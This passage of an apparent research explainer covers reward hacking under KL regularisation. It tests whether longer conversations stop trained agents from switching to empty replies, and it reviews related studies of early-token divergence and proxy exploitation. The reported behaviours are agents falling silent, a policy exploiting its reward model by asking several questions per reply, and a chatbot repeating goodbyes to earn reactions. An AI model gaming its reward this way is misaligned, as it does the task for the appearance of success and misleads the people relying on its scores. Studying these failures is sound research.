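The most useful comparison for long episodes came from training the agents further on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, which might be expected to make the agents look more like the base policy, with the same number of odd replies spread over a longer conversation.

With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as before, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. Most of the KL divergence from silence comes at the beginning, so a longer conversation has more of its replies after the switch to silence.

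| Total budget | Conversation length | Average per transcript token | Change in the share of empty replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 256 tokens | 0.039 nats | – |
| 10 nats | 512 tokens | 0.020 nats | About the same |
| 20 nats | 256 tokens | 0.078 nats | – |
| 20 nats | 512 tokens | 0.039 nats | Higher |

(The averages assume that the agent uses its whole budget. They would be higher per teacher token, because the student and the opening take up part of the transcript.)

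The first and last rows have the same average KL per token, but 20 nats over 512 tokens was enough for a lasting switch to silence, while 10 nats over 256 tokens was not. Both would count as equally safe under a limit on the average. That average is not high compared with earlier work, since Ziegler and colleagues allowed their model 10 nats over 24 tokens.

The agents trained for another 3 million steps on the longer conversations, and the paper doesn't describe a run that continued for as long at 256 tokens, so some of the increase at 20 nats could come from the extra training. The main point still holds, because halving the per-token divergence did not make empty replies rarer. Two lengths are also too few to show a trend, and 512 tokens is short compared with the transcripts of current agents.

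### Related tests since 2024

Cohen and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2025. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication and no other experiment that varies a conversation's length while holding its total divergence fixed. The follow-up by Ebtekar and Cohen is purely theoretical.

The closest test of the mechanism used mathematics problems. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared two base models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Along the trained models' answers, the KL divergence peaked at the first two tokens and then stayed small. This pattern is even more concentrated than the sparse changes in other reasoning models. Training raised the probability of a particular opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. These shifts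 alone require only about 0.7 nats in Olmo and 1.2 nats in Qwen.

When Wang and colleagues started the base Olmo model's answers with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the trained version. Those two tokens redirected answers that averaged about 6,700 tokens, much as a few blank replies redirected the conversation with the student, though here the change was an improvement.

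They also traced the effect to Olmo's training data, part of which contained synthetic reasoning examples, 83% of them opening with "Okay". When they replaced that word with "chicken" throughout the data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave an accuracy of 37.2%, up from 2.4% without the edit. So at least some of the patterns that a base model will continue for thousands of tokens are associations learned from its data rather than guesses about unfamiliar situations. A similar edit could test the blank-template explanation for Mixtral's silence, by removing such documents and measuring whether silence then requires more KL divergence from the base policy.

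Early divergence also appears in models trained on human preferences. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that the KL between a DPO-trained model and its reference was high at the first tokens and fell as the response went on. This fits a model that switches behavior early, using little KL, and then continues much as the reference would, but it doesn't show that the switch leads to undesirable responses.

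Other experiments support the weaker claim that agents exploit proxies in conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model against a simulated user, with the average score of its replies as the reward. Averaging removes the incentive to add replies, and the reward model could see earlier turns, which might have helped it penalize repetition. The policy still exploited the reward model, for example by asking several questions in one reply.

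*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a case closer to the silent teacher, in which a chatbot was trained to earn "love" reactions, which users tend to give at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to only 2.8% in the most strongly optimized version, but in one conversation the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn while the user typed gibberish.
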